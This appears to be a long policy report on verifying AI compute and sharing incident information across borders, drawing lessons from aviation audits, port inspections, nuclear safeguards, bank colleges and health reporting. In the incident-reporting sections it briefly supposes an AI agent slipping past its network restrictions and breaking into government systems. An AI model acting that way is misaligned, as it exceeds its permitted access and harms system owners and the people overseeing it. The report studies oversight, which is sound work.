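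A state that cannot verify what chips are doing can still verify that they are off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to shut down chips whose use inspectors could not check. This would be reliable, but it would be very expensive for a host that wants to earn money from its data centres.

Employees are a more practical source of information for now. They know what they are building, and Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would need little preparation. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company. Larkspur's developers are in California, so Malaysian inspectors might find only electricians and technicians on site.

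Even a reliable record of the training run would not show whether the finished model is safe. Testers have to use the model to find that out, sometimes with its safeguards removed, and the developer controls their access. Larkspur may keep the weights encrypted in Malaysia, or carry out post-training in California, so that the finished model is never in Malaysia. The Malaysian government could make testing a condition of using the data centre, but testers would still depend on Larkspur to provide a working model.

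Recent chips offer one way to test a model with less risk to the developer's secrets. The developer supplies the model, the testers supply their questions, and both sides agree on the code that runs the test. Both sides see the results, but neither sees the other's material. The UN board warns that this method probably would not withstand every attack by a state. The method also needs the developer's consent.

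### Dividing the work

No single government has everything it needs for these checks, so the host state and the state that supplies the chips would have to share them. A regional team could employ specialists whom small states could not afford individually.

| Method | Host state | Regional team | Chip-supplying state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Records imports, replacements and scrapped chips | Compares records across the region | Shares serial numbers and sales records |
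| Location checks | Requires operators to hand over results | Investigates unexpected locations | Gets chipmakers to provide the checks |
| Electricity | Gets readings from power companies | Estimates the number of chips | Gets chipmakers to share power data |
| Site inspection | Gives inspectors the right to enter | Chooses the sample and makes the visit | Passes on warnings about suspicious sales |
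| Workload records | Requires companies to keep them | Audits them and looks for divided orders | Requires its own cloud companies to cooperate |
| Hardware attestation | Finds sites for trials | Runs the trials | Gets chipmakers to let outside experts examine their designs |

The regional team should choose which sites to visit. A government that depends on data-centre investment may prefer not to find a violation, and inspectors who need its permission for each visit will be unable to surprise the operator. The host country's law should therefore give them a standing right to enter. Someone from the host's own regulator should go with them, partly to learn the work and partly because only the host can fine the operator under its law.

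It will be harder to get the supplier state to commit. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald, so it may welcome inspectors who share their findings. In return, a coalition could ask for serial numbers and warnings about suspicious sales. But the United States might refuse to share commercial secrets, or share only what helps it find chips bound for China. The register would then rely on import records, which would make it much harder for inspectors to notice chips that never went through customs.

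A host country with very little money should start with a register of chips, including their types and serial numbers, and a law that lets inspectors in. With these, even a small visiting team could check a sample of the register's entries, using electricity readings to decide where to go first. The country should also require cloud companies to start keeping customer and billing records now, because inspectors cannot recover records that nobody kept.

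## How well have joint audits and inspections worked in aviation, shipping and nuclear safeguards?

Outsiders have checked foreign aircraft, ships and nuclear plants for decades, often where the national authority was unable or unwilling to do it well. Aviation auditors examine the country's regulator. Port inspectors board a ship and check it directly, without relying on its regulator. Nuclear inspectors check the government's own accounts of its uranium and plutonium. Each method depends on something physical to inspect, and AI may not have an equivalent.

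### Auditing aviation regulators

Each state licenses its own pilots and airlines, and other states normally accept those licences. A passenger who boards a Thai aircraft in Frankfurt therefore relies on inspectors in Bangkok. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has audited national regulators since 1999 to check whether they apply those standards.

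ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains how auditors score a state's safety oversight. They work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, on subjects from pilot licensing to accident investigation. They mark an answer satisfactory only if the state can produce evidence. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

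The questions also fall into eight groups, which follow a regulator's work from passing a law to getting faults fixed. These are the global averages for 159 states:

| Part of the regulator's work | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Organisation and funding | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
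| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The overall average rose from 62.47% to 68.67%. African Pilot (2026) gives a more recent figure of 70.4%.

States have improved more at setting up a regulator than at using it. Scores in the first five rows rose by an average of 9.6 points, and those in the last three by 3.7. The gap is widest in Western and Central Africa, where the average score in 2024 was 83% for aviation law but 36% for resolving safety problems. Staffing is a large part of the problem. According to ICAO, 45% of states cannot ensure that their authorities recruit and keep enough qualified people, partly because airlines pay more.

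It is difficult to say how much of the improvement the audits caused. When ICAO audited states again, 50 scores rose by an average of 21 points and 39 fell by an average of 15. ICAO takes the net gain as a sign that its programme works, but the 39 falls show that a regulator can also get worse after an audit. Fatal accidents have become rarer since 1999 despite growing traffic, but ICAO acknowledges that aircraft also improved over that period. Nearly every state takes part, so there is no group of unaudited states to compare them with.

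Individual states can improve quickly. Nigeria's overall score rose from 70.23% to 91.45% by April 2026, according to African Pilot. The new score came from a validation visit, in which ICAO checks whether a state has corrected faults found earlier. Such a visit is more likely than a fresh audit to raise a score.

The audits are also infrequent. ICAO carried out about 36 full audits between 2022 and 2024, and at that rate it would need around 16 years to audit all 193 member states. It uses shorter visits and online reporting between full audits. States asked ICAO to postpone ten activities during those three years, and six states, including Somalia and Yemen, have never had an audit.

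### Thailand's ten years without a top rating

ICAO cannot ground an airline, so the penalties come from states that airlines want to fly to. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts foreign regulators in one of two categories. Airlines overseen by a Category 2 regulator cannot start new services to the United States or expand existing ones. The EU has kept a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single airline, or every airline certified by a state whose oversight it considers inadequate.

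Thailand had held the top US aviation safety rating, Category 1, since 1997, according to CAPA's *Thailand regains Category 1 safety rating from US FAA*. In early 2015 ICAO auditors found serious faults in how Thailand certified its airlines, and in June ICAO publicly flagged a "significant safety concern". The FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 in December. *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the FAA cited a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods.

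Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), which made the airlines reapply for their certificates. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's US rating until 22 April 2025, seven and a half years later. CAAT says that an FAA reassessment began in November 2024 and produced 36 findings. The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025) dates those findings to 2015, but CAAT is more likely to have the date right because it had to answer them. American officials made their final assessment on 10–12 March 2025. United Airlines returned to Bangkok on 26 October 2025 after more than 11 years, according to CAAT (2025).

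Thailand's case is good evidence that an outside audit can push a government into rebuilding a regulator, because the new authority followed within months of ICAO's finding. It is weaker evidence that the American penalty had much effect. According to ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1*, no airline was flying between Thailand and the United States when the FAA restored the rating, so Thai airlines may not have lost much business on that route. The rating probably had more effect through other countries, since some, such as South Korea, align their own policy with it, according to The Pattaya News.

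### Sharing aviation inspectors

A state that cannot afford enough inspectors can share them with other states. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority oversees aviation for six small island states. Kenya and its neighbours align their regulations and lend one another inspectors through an agency of the East African Community, but each country keeps its own regulator and issues its own certificates. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency goes further and certifies aircraft designs for the whole bloc.

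ICAO encourages states without enough staff or money to delegate work to regional bodies of this kind. It also warns that a state remains responsible for safety whatever it delegates, and that it needs its own staff to work with the regional body and understand its reports. Each member of a regional AI inspectorate would likewise need a few officials who could understand a report on a data centre and decide how to respond.

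A state can turn away a foreign airliner whatever the airline's home state thinks, because the plane has to land there. States have a partial equivalent for closed AI models. Kenya, for example, could forbid its banks to buy from Larkspur. But a model sold over the internet doesn't have to pass through a checkpoint like an airport, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

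The balance of power is also different in AI. The United States could put pressure on Thailand because Thai airlines wanted American passengers. Few deployment states could put similar pressure on the United States, so aviation-style ratings would suit compute host states better. A supplier state could approve chips more readily for hosts whose regulators had passed a joint audit. One proposal for certifying states' oversight of AI borrows partly from aviation.

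### Inspecting ships in port

A ship is subject to the safety rules of the state where it is registered, known as the flag state. Owners may choose a flag state for its low fees, taxes or standards even though they have almost no connection with it, a practice known as flying a flag of convenience. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have the largest registries, and most of the ships on them belong to foreigners. A flag state that earns fees from each ship has a reason to be lenient, and may never see the ship.

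Port state control backs up the checks made by the country where a ship is registered. When a foreign ship docks, inspectors from the port's government can board it, check its certificates and equipment, and detain it until the owner fixes serious faults. European maritime authorities agreed in Paris in 1982 to coordinate these inspections, four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled oil on the coast of Brittany. The agreement, usually called the Paris MoU, now has 27 active members, including Canada. Similar agreements cover other regions.

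The members share a database, so a ship inspected in Rotterdam need not go through the same inspection in Hamburg a week later. The database also gives each ship a risk profile. A ship gets points for things like repeated detentions or a badly run owner, as the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* sets out. To count as low-risk, it needs, among other things, a well-performing flag state that has undergone an international audit, and no more than five defects at any inspection in the past three years. The Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* fixes the interval between inspections:

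- High-risk ships are due 5–6 months after their last inspection.
- Standard-risk ships are due after 10–12 months.
- Low-risk ships are due after 24–36 months.

Once that period has passed, members must inspect the ship. A collision or similar warning sign can bring the inspection forward. Owners of well-run ships save time and money, and inspectors can spend more of both on badly run ships.

### Grading flags and their surveyors

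The Paris MoU also grades the flag states by how often its members detain their ships over three years. It takes a 7% detention rate as its yardstick and allows a margin for luck. Cameroon's ships went through 138 inspections from 2023 to 2025, so the yardstick allows for 9.66 detentions:

- Upper limit: 9.66 + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(138 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 15
- Lower limit: 9.66 − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(138 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 4

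*Port State Control* (2026), the Paris MoU's annual report for 2025, lists 40 flags as white, 19 as grey and 10 as black. A flag goes on the Black List if its detentions exceed an upper limit, on the White List if they fall below a lower limit, and on the Grey List if they are in between. Cameroon came last, with 44 detentions.

Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are all on the White List, which suggests that a large open registry can meet the standard when ports make low standards expensive. But the standard is fairly generous, because a flag can qualify with a worse-than-average detention rate as long as the rate is clearly below 7%. Inspectors detained 5.4% of the Panamanian ships they inspected in 2025, compared with 4.18% of ships overall.

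Many flag states also leave technical surveys to private companies, which check a ship's hull and machinery and issue certificates on the state's behalf. The Paris MoU grades these companies too, by counting how often ships are detained for faults the company should have dealt with. The American Bureau of Shipping had five such detentions in 6,270 inspections over three years, while a group of small companies had 35 in 342. Governments that rely on private AI auditors could copy this cheaply by keeping a shared record of every case in which a later test or incident contradicted the auditor. A small regulator could then choose an auditor without judging its technical work.

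### Are the ships safer?

Members of the Paris MoU on port state control carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025. They found faults on ships in 60% of inspections, detained ships 688 times and banned 19 ships from their ports. The detention rate has risen from 2.94% in 2020 to about 4.2%. The Paris MoU looked for a particular kind of fault behind the recent increase but did not find one. The detention rate alone is a poor measure of safety because it could rise either when ships get worse or when inspectors get better at choosing which ships to inspect.

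Inspections seem to get ships repaired. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) found that faults fell by 63% from one inspection to the next among 874 repeat inspections in Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. Some of that fall may be chance, since a ship with unusually many faults on one visit will tend to have fewer on the next. Owners who expect another inspection may also fix only what inspectors check.

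Evidence about accidents is more mixed. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, could measure an effect of inspections on the probability of very serious casualties, but not of less serious ones. Heij and Knapp (2019), in *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents*, found very little correlation between a ship's probability of detention and its probability of a serious incident. They recommend using past incidents as well as past detentions to choose which ships to inspect. The Tokyo agreement, which covers Asia and the Pacific, claims a strong correlation between its detention rate and the falling casualty rate in its region, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. This claim and Heij and Knapp's finding can both be true, because detention and casualty rates can move together across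 a region even if inspectors are detaining the wrong ships.

The largest study is *Predicting inspection outcomes and evaluating port state control* (2024), which draws on 790,000 inspections worldwide. Port state control is meant to find dangerous ships, but more than 70% of the ships that had serious incidents in 2020 and 2021 had not been inspected, and inspectors had detained only 2.5%. The pandemic accounts for some of this, as inspections under the Paris agreement fell from almost 18,000 in 2019 to 13,169 in 2020. The 70% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of accident-free ships had not been inspected.

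Inspectors in different regions also seem to apply the same rules differently. Under the agreement for West and Central Africa, inspectors found faults in 8% of inspections in 2024 and detained 0.62% of ships, according to the Abuja MoU's *Report of Annual Port State Inspection Data (APSID 2024)*. Better ships could explain the contrast with Europe, but there is also a gap among ships under the same flag. Inspectors found faults on 53% of visits to Singapore-flagged ships in the Paris region in 2025, but on 11% in the African region in 2024. These were not necessarily the same ships, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the African inspectors look less closely or have less time. A joint regime for data centres could have the same problem if each host state used its own inspectors. Mixed teams would help, as would having a second team repeat some inspections.

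Port inspections miss ships that do not dock. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships pass through European coastal waters without calling at a port, and that more ships are using false flags and forged certificates.

### Is a data centre like a port?

A ship has to dock to earn money, and it carries most of the evidence an inspector needs. The inspector can see a rusted fire door, for example, without the owner's help. Data centres, like ports, are fixed, hard to hide when large, and subject to local law, so a host state could hold up a training run as a port holds up a ship. But inspecting the building would not reveal a model's faults, and a run may last only a few months, so an annual inspection could miss it entirely. A model that a developer uses in-house and never sells in the countries it might harm is like a ship that passes without docking.

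The shared rules may matter as much as the ports' physical control over ships. If only Rotterdam inspected ships strictly, some owners would use Antwerp instead. Because both ports apply the Paris rules, neither loses much trade by detaining a ship, and EU law makes inspections compulsory for member states. Similarly, Malaysia would find it easier to delay Larkspur's training run if Thailand and Indonesia had agreed to do the same. The shipping model would be much less useful against a developer that trained only in its home state, because no foreign state would host the training.

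### Weighing nuclear material

Most countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 not to acquire nuclear weapons. They let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check this through a system called safeguards. The government does much of the work, since it must keep an account of all the nuclear material in the country and report changes to the agency. Inspectors then compare the account with the material by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and taking samples. The agency uses seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

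The calculation is the same as in a shop's stocktake:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 90 kg. If inspectors measure 407 kg at the end, 3 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a state to make a bomb, so it tries to notice a loss of that size in time to act. This is difficult at a large plant. If 8,000 kg passes through in a year, a measurement error of 0.1% could hide the loss of 8 kg.

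Many countries have almost no nuclear material, and full inspections there would waste time. Since the 1970s the IAEA has offered them a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the reporting and inspection. A state could qualify with up to ten tonnes of natural uranium or one kilogram of plutonium, as long as it had no material in a nuclear plant. About a hundred states have adopted some version of it.

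Under the original protocol, a state could claim to be below the limits without giving the agency a full inventory, and inspectors had very little right to check. In 2005 the IAEA's governing board revised the text. Under the revised version, a state has to submit an initial inventory and allow inspections, and it cannot use the exemption if it has a nuclear plant or has decided to build one. But the change applied to states with the old version only if they agreed to it. Saudi Arabia kept the old terms until the end of 2024, although it had been building a small research reactor for years.

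A similar exemption would make sense for AI. Kenya should not have to pay for a full inspection regime if it has only a few hundred advanced chips. It should still give a coalition an inventory, accept an occasional visit, and lose the exemption automatically once its imports pass the limit. The coalition would also have to add up a company's chips across all exempt states, so that Larkspur could not stay just under the limit in each of them.

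### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a full safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the nuclear material Iraq had declared. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme and let inspectors search for it. The inspectors found that Iraq had been trying for years to enrich uranium in secret, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha and partly at a large site called Tarmiya. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying away the enrichment equipment.

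The inspectors had done much of what their rules required. Those rules focused on whether the declared material was still in place, and gave inspectors few practical ways to check whether the declaration was complete. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason to suspect a particular site, and it had no regular supply of satellite images or intelligence.

In 1992, the IAEA's chemists analysed samples from North Korea and showed that it had falsely declared how much plutonium it had separated. The agency asked in February 1993 to inspect two further sites. North Korea refused, and the agency could not compel it to allow access. The next month, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

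In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol to close the gap that Iraq had exposed. A state that adopts it must also report activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for tiny particles that enrichment leaves behind. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force. Adoption is still voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021.

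If inspectors visited only the data centres declared on an AI register, they would repeat the mistake of the older nuclear safeguards. They would also need the right to visit undeclared sites and information about where to look. Electricity and satellite records can provide that information only for large sites.

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium, because they come in whole units with serial numbers and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. A stocktake would not reveal the theft of model weights, however, because a thief who copied Larkspur's weights would leave the originals in place. Limits would also be harder to set. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little, whereas developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A coalition that exempted small users of compute would therefore have to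 review the limit regularly, and states would have to agree in advance to accept each revised limit.

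## How have states shared information about firms and dangers across borders?

Inspectors learn only about the places they visit. For everything else, a government depends on what companies and other governments tell it, and they usually have something to lose by sharing bad news. A bank may lose depositors, and a country may lose tourists. Bank supervisors, tax authorities and health ministries have all faced this problem, as AI regulators do now.

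### BCCI, the bank that nobody supervised

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) spread into more than 60 countries, according to Hansard (1992), the record of Britain's parliament. No supervisor or accountant could see the whole group. BCCI registered one of its two main banks in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, did little business in either place, and ran the group from London. For years, each main bank had a different auditor.

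*The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on BCCI, describes how several supervisors distrusted BCCI but none wanted to take charge of it. Luxembourg's officials complained that 98% of BCCI's activities lay outside their jurisdiction. In 1985 they suggested an arrangement that would have made the Bank of England the lead supervisor, but the Bank discouraged it. One of its directors later explained, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

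Luxembourg then pressed for a "college", a group of supervisors who would meet and share what they knew. It first met in 1988, with members from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland. Members considered inviting the United States, but Swaleh Naqvi, one of BCCI's top managers, objected that a larger college would be unmanageable. He had a stronger motive for keeping the Americans out, because BCCI had secretly gained control of First American, a bank in Washington, by lending money to the people who posed as its owners. The US Federal Reserve would have understood at once from those loans that BCCI controlled the bank.

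BCCI's college of supervisors still learned much about the bank. At its first meeting it heard about very large loans to a few customers, but it set no timetable for reducing them. In spring 1989 the auditors, Price Waterhouse, said that some of the largest borrowers were not even paying interest. The supervisors made no specific requests, and the auditors approved the accounts. Early in 1990 Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that BCCI's managers had given it false information, and in April it reported transactions that were "false and deceitful".

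The Bank of England kept this secret while it tried to rescue BCCI with money from the government of Abu Dhabi, the main shareholder. The Federal Reserve had asked for information about the First American loans, and the Bank of England withheld that too. The Senate report estimates that this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. The Federal Reserve eventually heard about the loans from Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, who was preparing a criminal case. Supervisors around the world closed BCCI on 5 July 1991.

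The danger of a run gave the Bank a serious reason to keep its concerns from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from another supervisor, who could also have kept them secret. Its governor told MPs that a hint of trouble from the Bank would be "the kiss of death" for any bank, because depositors would rush to take out their money. Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, also argued in the 1992 debate that earlier closure might not have reduced the losses.

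More information would not have fixed every failure in the supervision of BCCI. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the British inquiry, found "a rooted unwillingness to believe ill of BCCI" in the Bank of England's head of supervision, according to The Independent. American agencies also failed to share what they knew. The CIA told the Treasury in 1985 and 1986 that BCCI owned First American, but the Treasury did not inform the Federal Reserve. Australia's Medicare agency was similarly slow to tell the country's AI Safety Institute about OpenAI's agent.

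### Supervisory colleges since BCCI

A year after the closure, bank supervisors from a group of rich countries agreed on new rules. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out four:

- A capable authority in the bank's home country supervises its worldwide business as a whole.
- The home and host supervisors both consent before the bank opens in a new country.
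- The home supervisor can gather information from the bank's foreign offices.
- A host supervisor that finds any of these conditions unmet can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The fourth standard gives countries a reason to follow the other three, because host countries may block the expansion of banks that are badly supervised at home. Under these rules, any host could have turned BCCI away for lack of a proper home supervisor. But the committee decided that supervisors would still have to settle case by case what to tell one another, so the standards did little to address the Bank of England's silence towards the Federal Reserve.

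The Basle Committee's minimum standards were also voluntary. *International Banking* (1994), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, pointed out that supervisors did not know how far their foreign counterparts followed the standards, and suggested a central store of information on national practices. A law article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation. The United States had already passed a stricter law in 1991, which makes approval for a foreign bank depend on comprehensive supervision in its home country, whereas the standards let a host country admit a poorly supervised bank if the host supervises the local offices itself.

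Colleges are now a normal part of banking supervision. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026) describes them as continuing relationships, maintained through meetings, calls and secure websites. The home supervisor runs the college, chooses its members, and may put a few supervisors of the bank's most important offices in a "core" college and the rest in a wider one. Most colleges do not take decisions. Members of a larger college may share less information, according to the guidance.

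Supervisors say that colleges work fairly well, although the home supervisors who run them are more satisfied than the host supervisors who attend. In the Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017), members reported that information-sharing had improved. Core members received the most information, and some host supervisors did not understand how home supervisors chose members. Most hosts thought they had contributed little or nothing to discussions about crisis preparation. The confidentiality agreements that are meant to build trust are not legally enforceable. The EU's banking authority (EBA, 2025) found that colleges dealing with money laundering exchange information effectively but do not yet act together on problems that affect several parts of a banking group.

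A college for Larkspur would probably exclude Kenya, because Kenyan customers might provide only 0.1% of Larkspur's revenue even if half of Kenya's banks relied on its model. The Basel guidance partly addresses this problem. Under the guidance, home supervisors should consider a bank's importance to the host country as well as the host's importance to the bank, and should give their reasons if an excluded supervisor asks. An AI college should adopt both rules. It would also need someone to run it, and the United States has no federal supervisor of frontier developers. The EU's AI Office could start a college, but it could share only what it had managed to obtain from American companies.

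### Tax data for those who can keep it secret

Tax authorities have reduced the need to decide case by case whether to share information. A government that suspected someone of hiding money abroad used to have to ask the other country about that person, which was difficult unless it already had much of the information. The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, makes this exchange automatic. Banks identify customers who are tax residents of other countries and report their balances and income to the local tax authority every year. That authority sends the data to the country where the customer is a tax resident. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

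Banks report every account covered, so a report does not imply wrongdoing, and a bank cannot protect a valuable client by deciding that the case isn't serious enough to report.

But before a country can receive data, it normally has to collect the same information from its own banks and send it abroad, and it has to satisfy outside assessors that it can keep what it receives confidential. The second condition is sensible, since hackers stole the records of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019, and other countries stopped sending it account data for a time. Both conditions are hard for a poor country to meet. It has to pay for secure computers, trained staff and a reporting system that mostly benefits other countries, because few foreigners keep money in its banks. Most low-income states still receive nothing through the system, although some of their richest residents hold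 money in the countries that take part.

Powerful states can get data without fully reciprocating. The United States never joined the Common Reporting Standard, under which countries exchange data on bank accounts. It gets data under its own 2010 law, which puts a 30% tax on certain American payments to foreign banks that don't report their American customers, and it sends back less than it receives. Several tax havens send data without asking for any. States can therefore agree to one-way exchange, and a coalition could offer it to countries like Kenya, which will have few AI incidents of their own to report.

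### Ebola, Omicron and the cost of honesty

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, require a government to assess a possible health emergency within 48 hours. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours.

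The deadline did not help much with Ebola, because it runs only once somebody recognises the problem. The West African epidemic probably began in Guinea in December 2013, but local health workers mistook the first cases for other diseases, and Guinea did not identify and report Ebola until March 2014. It lacked the laboratories and trained staff to detect the virus sooner, the kind of weakness that health-capacity scores are meant to reveal. The WHO then took until 8 August to declare an international emergency, by which time more than 900 people had died. Internal emails later showed that WHO officials had worried that a declaration might harm the affected countries' economies.

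On 24 November 2021 South Africa told the WHO about a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, later named Omicron. Within two days Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. Dutch scientists then found the variant in samples taken in the Netherlands before the bans. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its ability to detect variants quickly.

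The health regulations are supposed to prevent this. A state that goes beyond the WHO's advice has to give scientific reasons, and the WHO can ask it to reconsider. But the WHO cannot punish the state, and a minister facing a new virus may think that delaying its arrival by a few days is worth some damage to another country's tourism.

South Africa reported the variant anyway. Its scientists were used to sharing virus sequences openly, and another country would probably have found the variant soon. The regulations also let the WHO use press articles and other unofficial reports, then ask the government concerned to confirm them. A government gains less by concealing a danger when someone else is likely to report it. AI has few such independent sources, because most evidence of a failure is in the developer's own logs.

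### Who has to report an AI incident?

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

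California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's emergency services office. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. There is no equivalent federal law. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, notes that bills on the subject have stalled in Congress and that the White House Accord neither requires companies to notify regulators nor sets deadlines.

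None of these rules would require Larkspur to tell the Kenyan government about an incident in Kenya. But the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, so Kenya could ask for such an agreement. California's law lets officials pass reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but does not mention foreign governments.

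The rules also fail to capture most near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Suppose Larkspur's agent gets past its network restrictions and an engineer stops it before it reaches anyone else's computers. Nobody has died, and no infrastructure has failed. A report might bring investigators, lawsuits and bad press, and show competitors what the agent can do. Larkspur also may not understand what happened, just as OpenAI's engineers took weeks to grasp the importance of the traffic they noticed in May 2026.

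A legal duty alone may not be enough. Like a host state that profits from lax oversight, Larkspur would weigh the likely penalty against what it gains by keeping quiet, which here is the lost business and legal fees that a report would bring. These are invented figures:

| Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed to make silence unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5% | More than $100 million |
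| $5 million | 25% | More than $20 million |
| $1 million | 5% | More than $20 million |
| $1 million | 25% | More than $4 million |

Protecting the reporter can therefore have as much effect as raising the penalty fivefold. This should appeal to a regulator with little leverage, which can promise confidentiality more credibly than it can threaten a $100 million fine.

American aviation has used this approach since 1976. Pilots and other staff report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes what others can learn. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation, but not for a crime or a deliberate act. The scheme would be harder to copy in AI because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, so competitors could often guess which developer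 a report described. Developers might also report everything in the hope of immunity. The protection should cover prompt reports of near misses, and should not excuse a company from compensating victims or fixing the fault.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have the most to report, but they are also each other's main rivals. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI. China confirmed the agreement the next day but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and neither defines an incident or sets a deadline.

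Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that the United States and China would each be able to notify the other quickly of serious incidents linked to their own models. The two governments also planned to exchange good practice on testing models before release.

By the middle of the month, the channel was still not working. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use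 AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement is separate from the incident channel, and public reports up to 21 November did not mention the channel opening.

Even with a working line, each government first has to learn of an incident. In the United States, a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways to report break-ins and similar events, but Delo points out that it is not a regulator. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share the job and some lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work in private institutes that cannot demand to see a company's logs.

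The channel has one advantage over the other systems, which is that a government may gain by reporting. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call from Washington could prevent a dangerous response. That incentive is strongest when the victim is a nuclear power. If the same agent broke into a Kenyan ministry, Washington would have much less to fear from staying silent, and the published texts would not oblige it to tell Nairobi.

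### Rules for a coalition

The existing systems make different choices about who reports, how fast, who may read the report and how to protect the reporter.

| System | Who reports | How fast | Who may read it | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank colleges | Supervisors | Promptly, with no fixed deadline | Members, with most going to the core | Confidentiality agreements |
| Tax data | Banks, through their tax authority | Every year | The customer's country, if it qualifies | Every bank has the same duty |
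| Disease outbreaks | Governments | 24 hours after assessment | The WHO, then other states | Restrictions need scientific reasons, but the WHO cannot enforce this |
| EU rules for frontier models | Developers | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and national authorities | Confidentiality |
| US–China channel | Governments | Not announced | The other government | Not announced |

A coalition should give the developer the first duty to report, because the developer has the logs. The developer should notify the coalition and the affected country at the same time, so that a slow or embarrassed home state cannot delay the warning. Cloud companies and employees should also have a protected way to report, since a developer that expects someone else to report has less reason to stay silent.

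A developer cannot give both a fast warning and a complete explanation by the same deadline. OpenAI waited for more facts before it told Australia about the Medicare breach. Developers could send a short notice within 24 hours of suspecting serious harm to outsiders, then a fuller account within, say, 15 days. The first notice would sometimes be wrong, so the rules should let a developer correct it without penalty.

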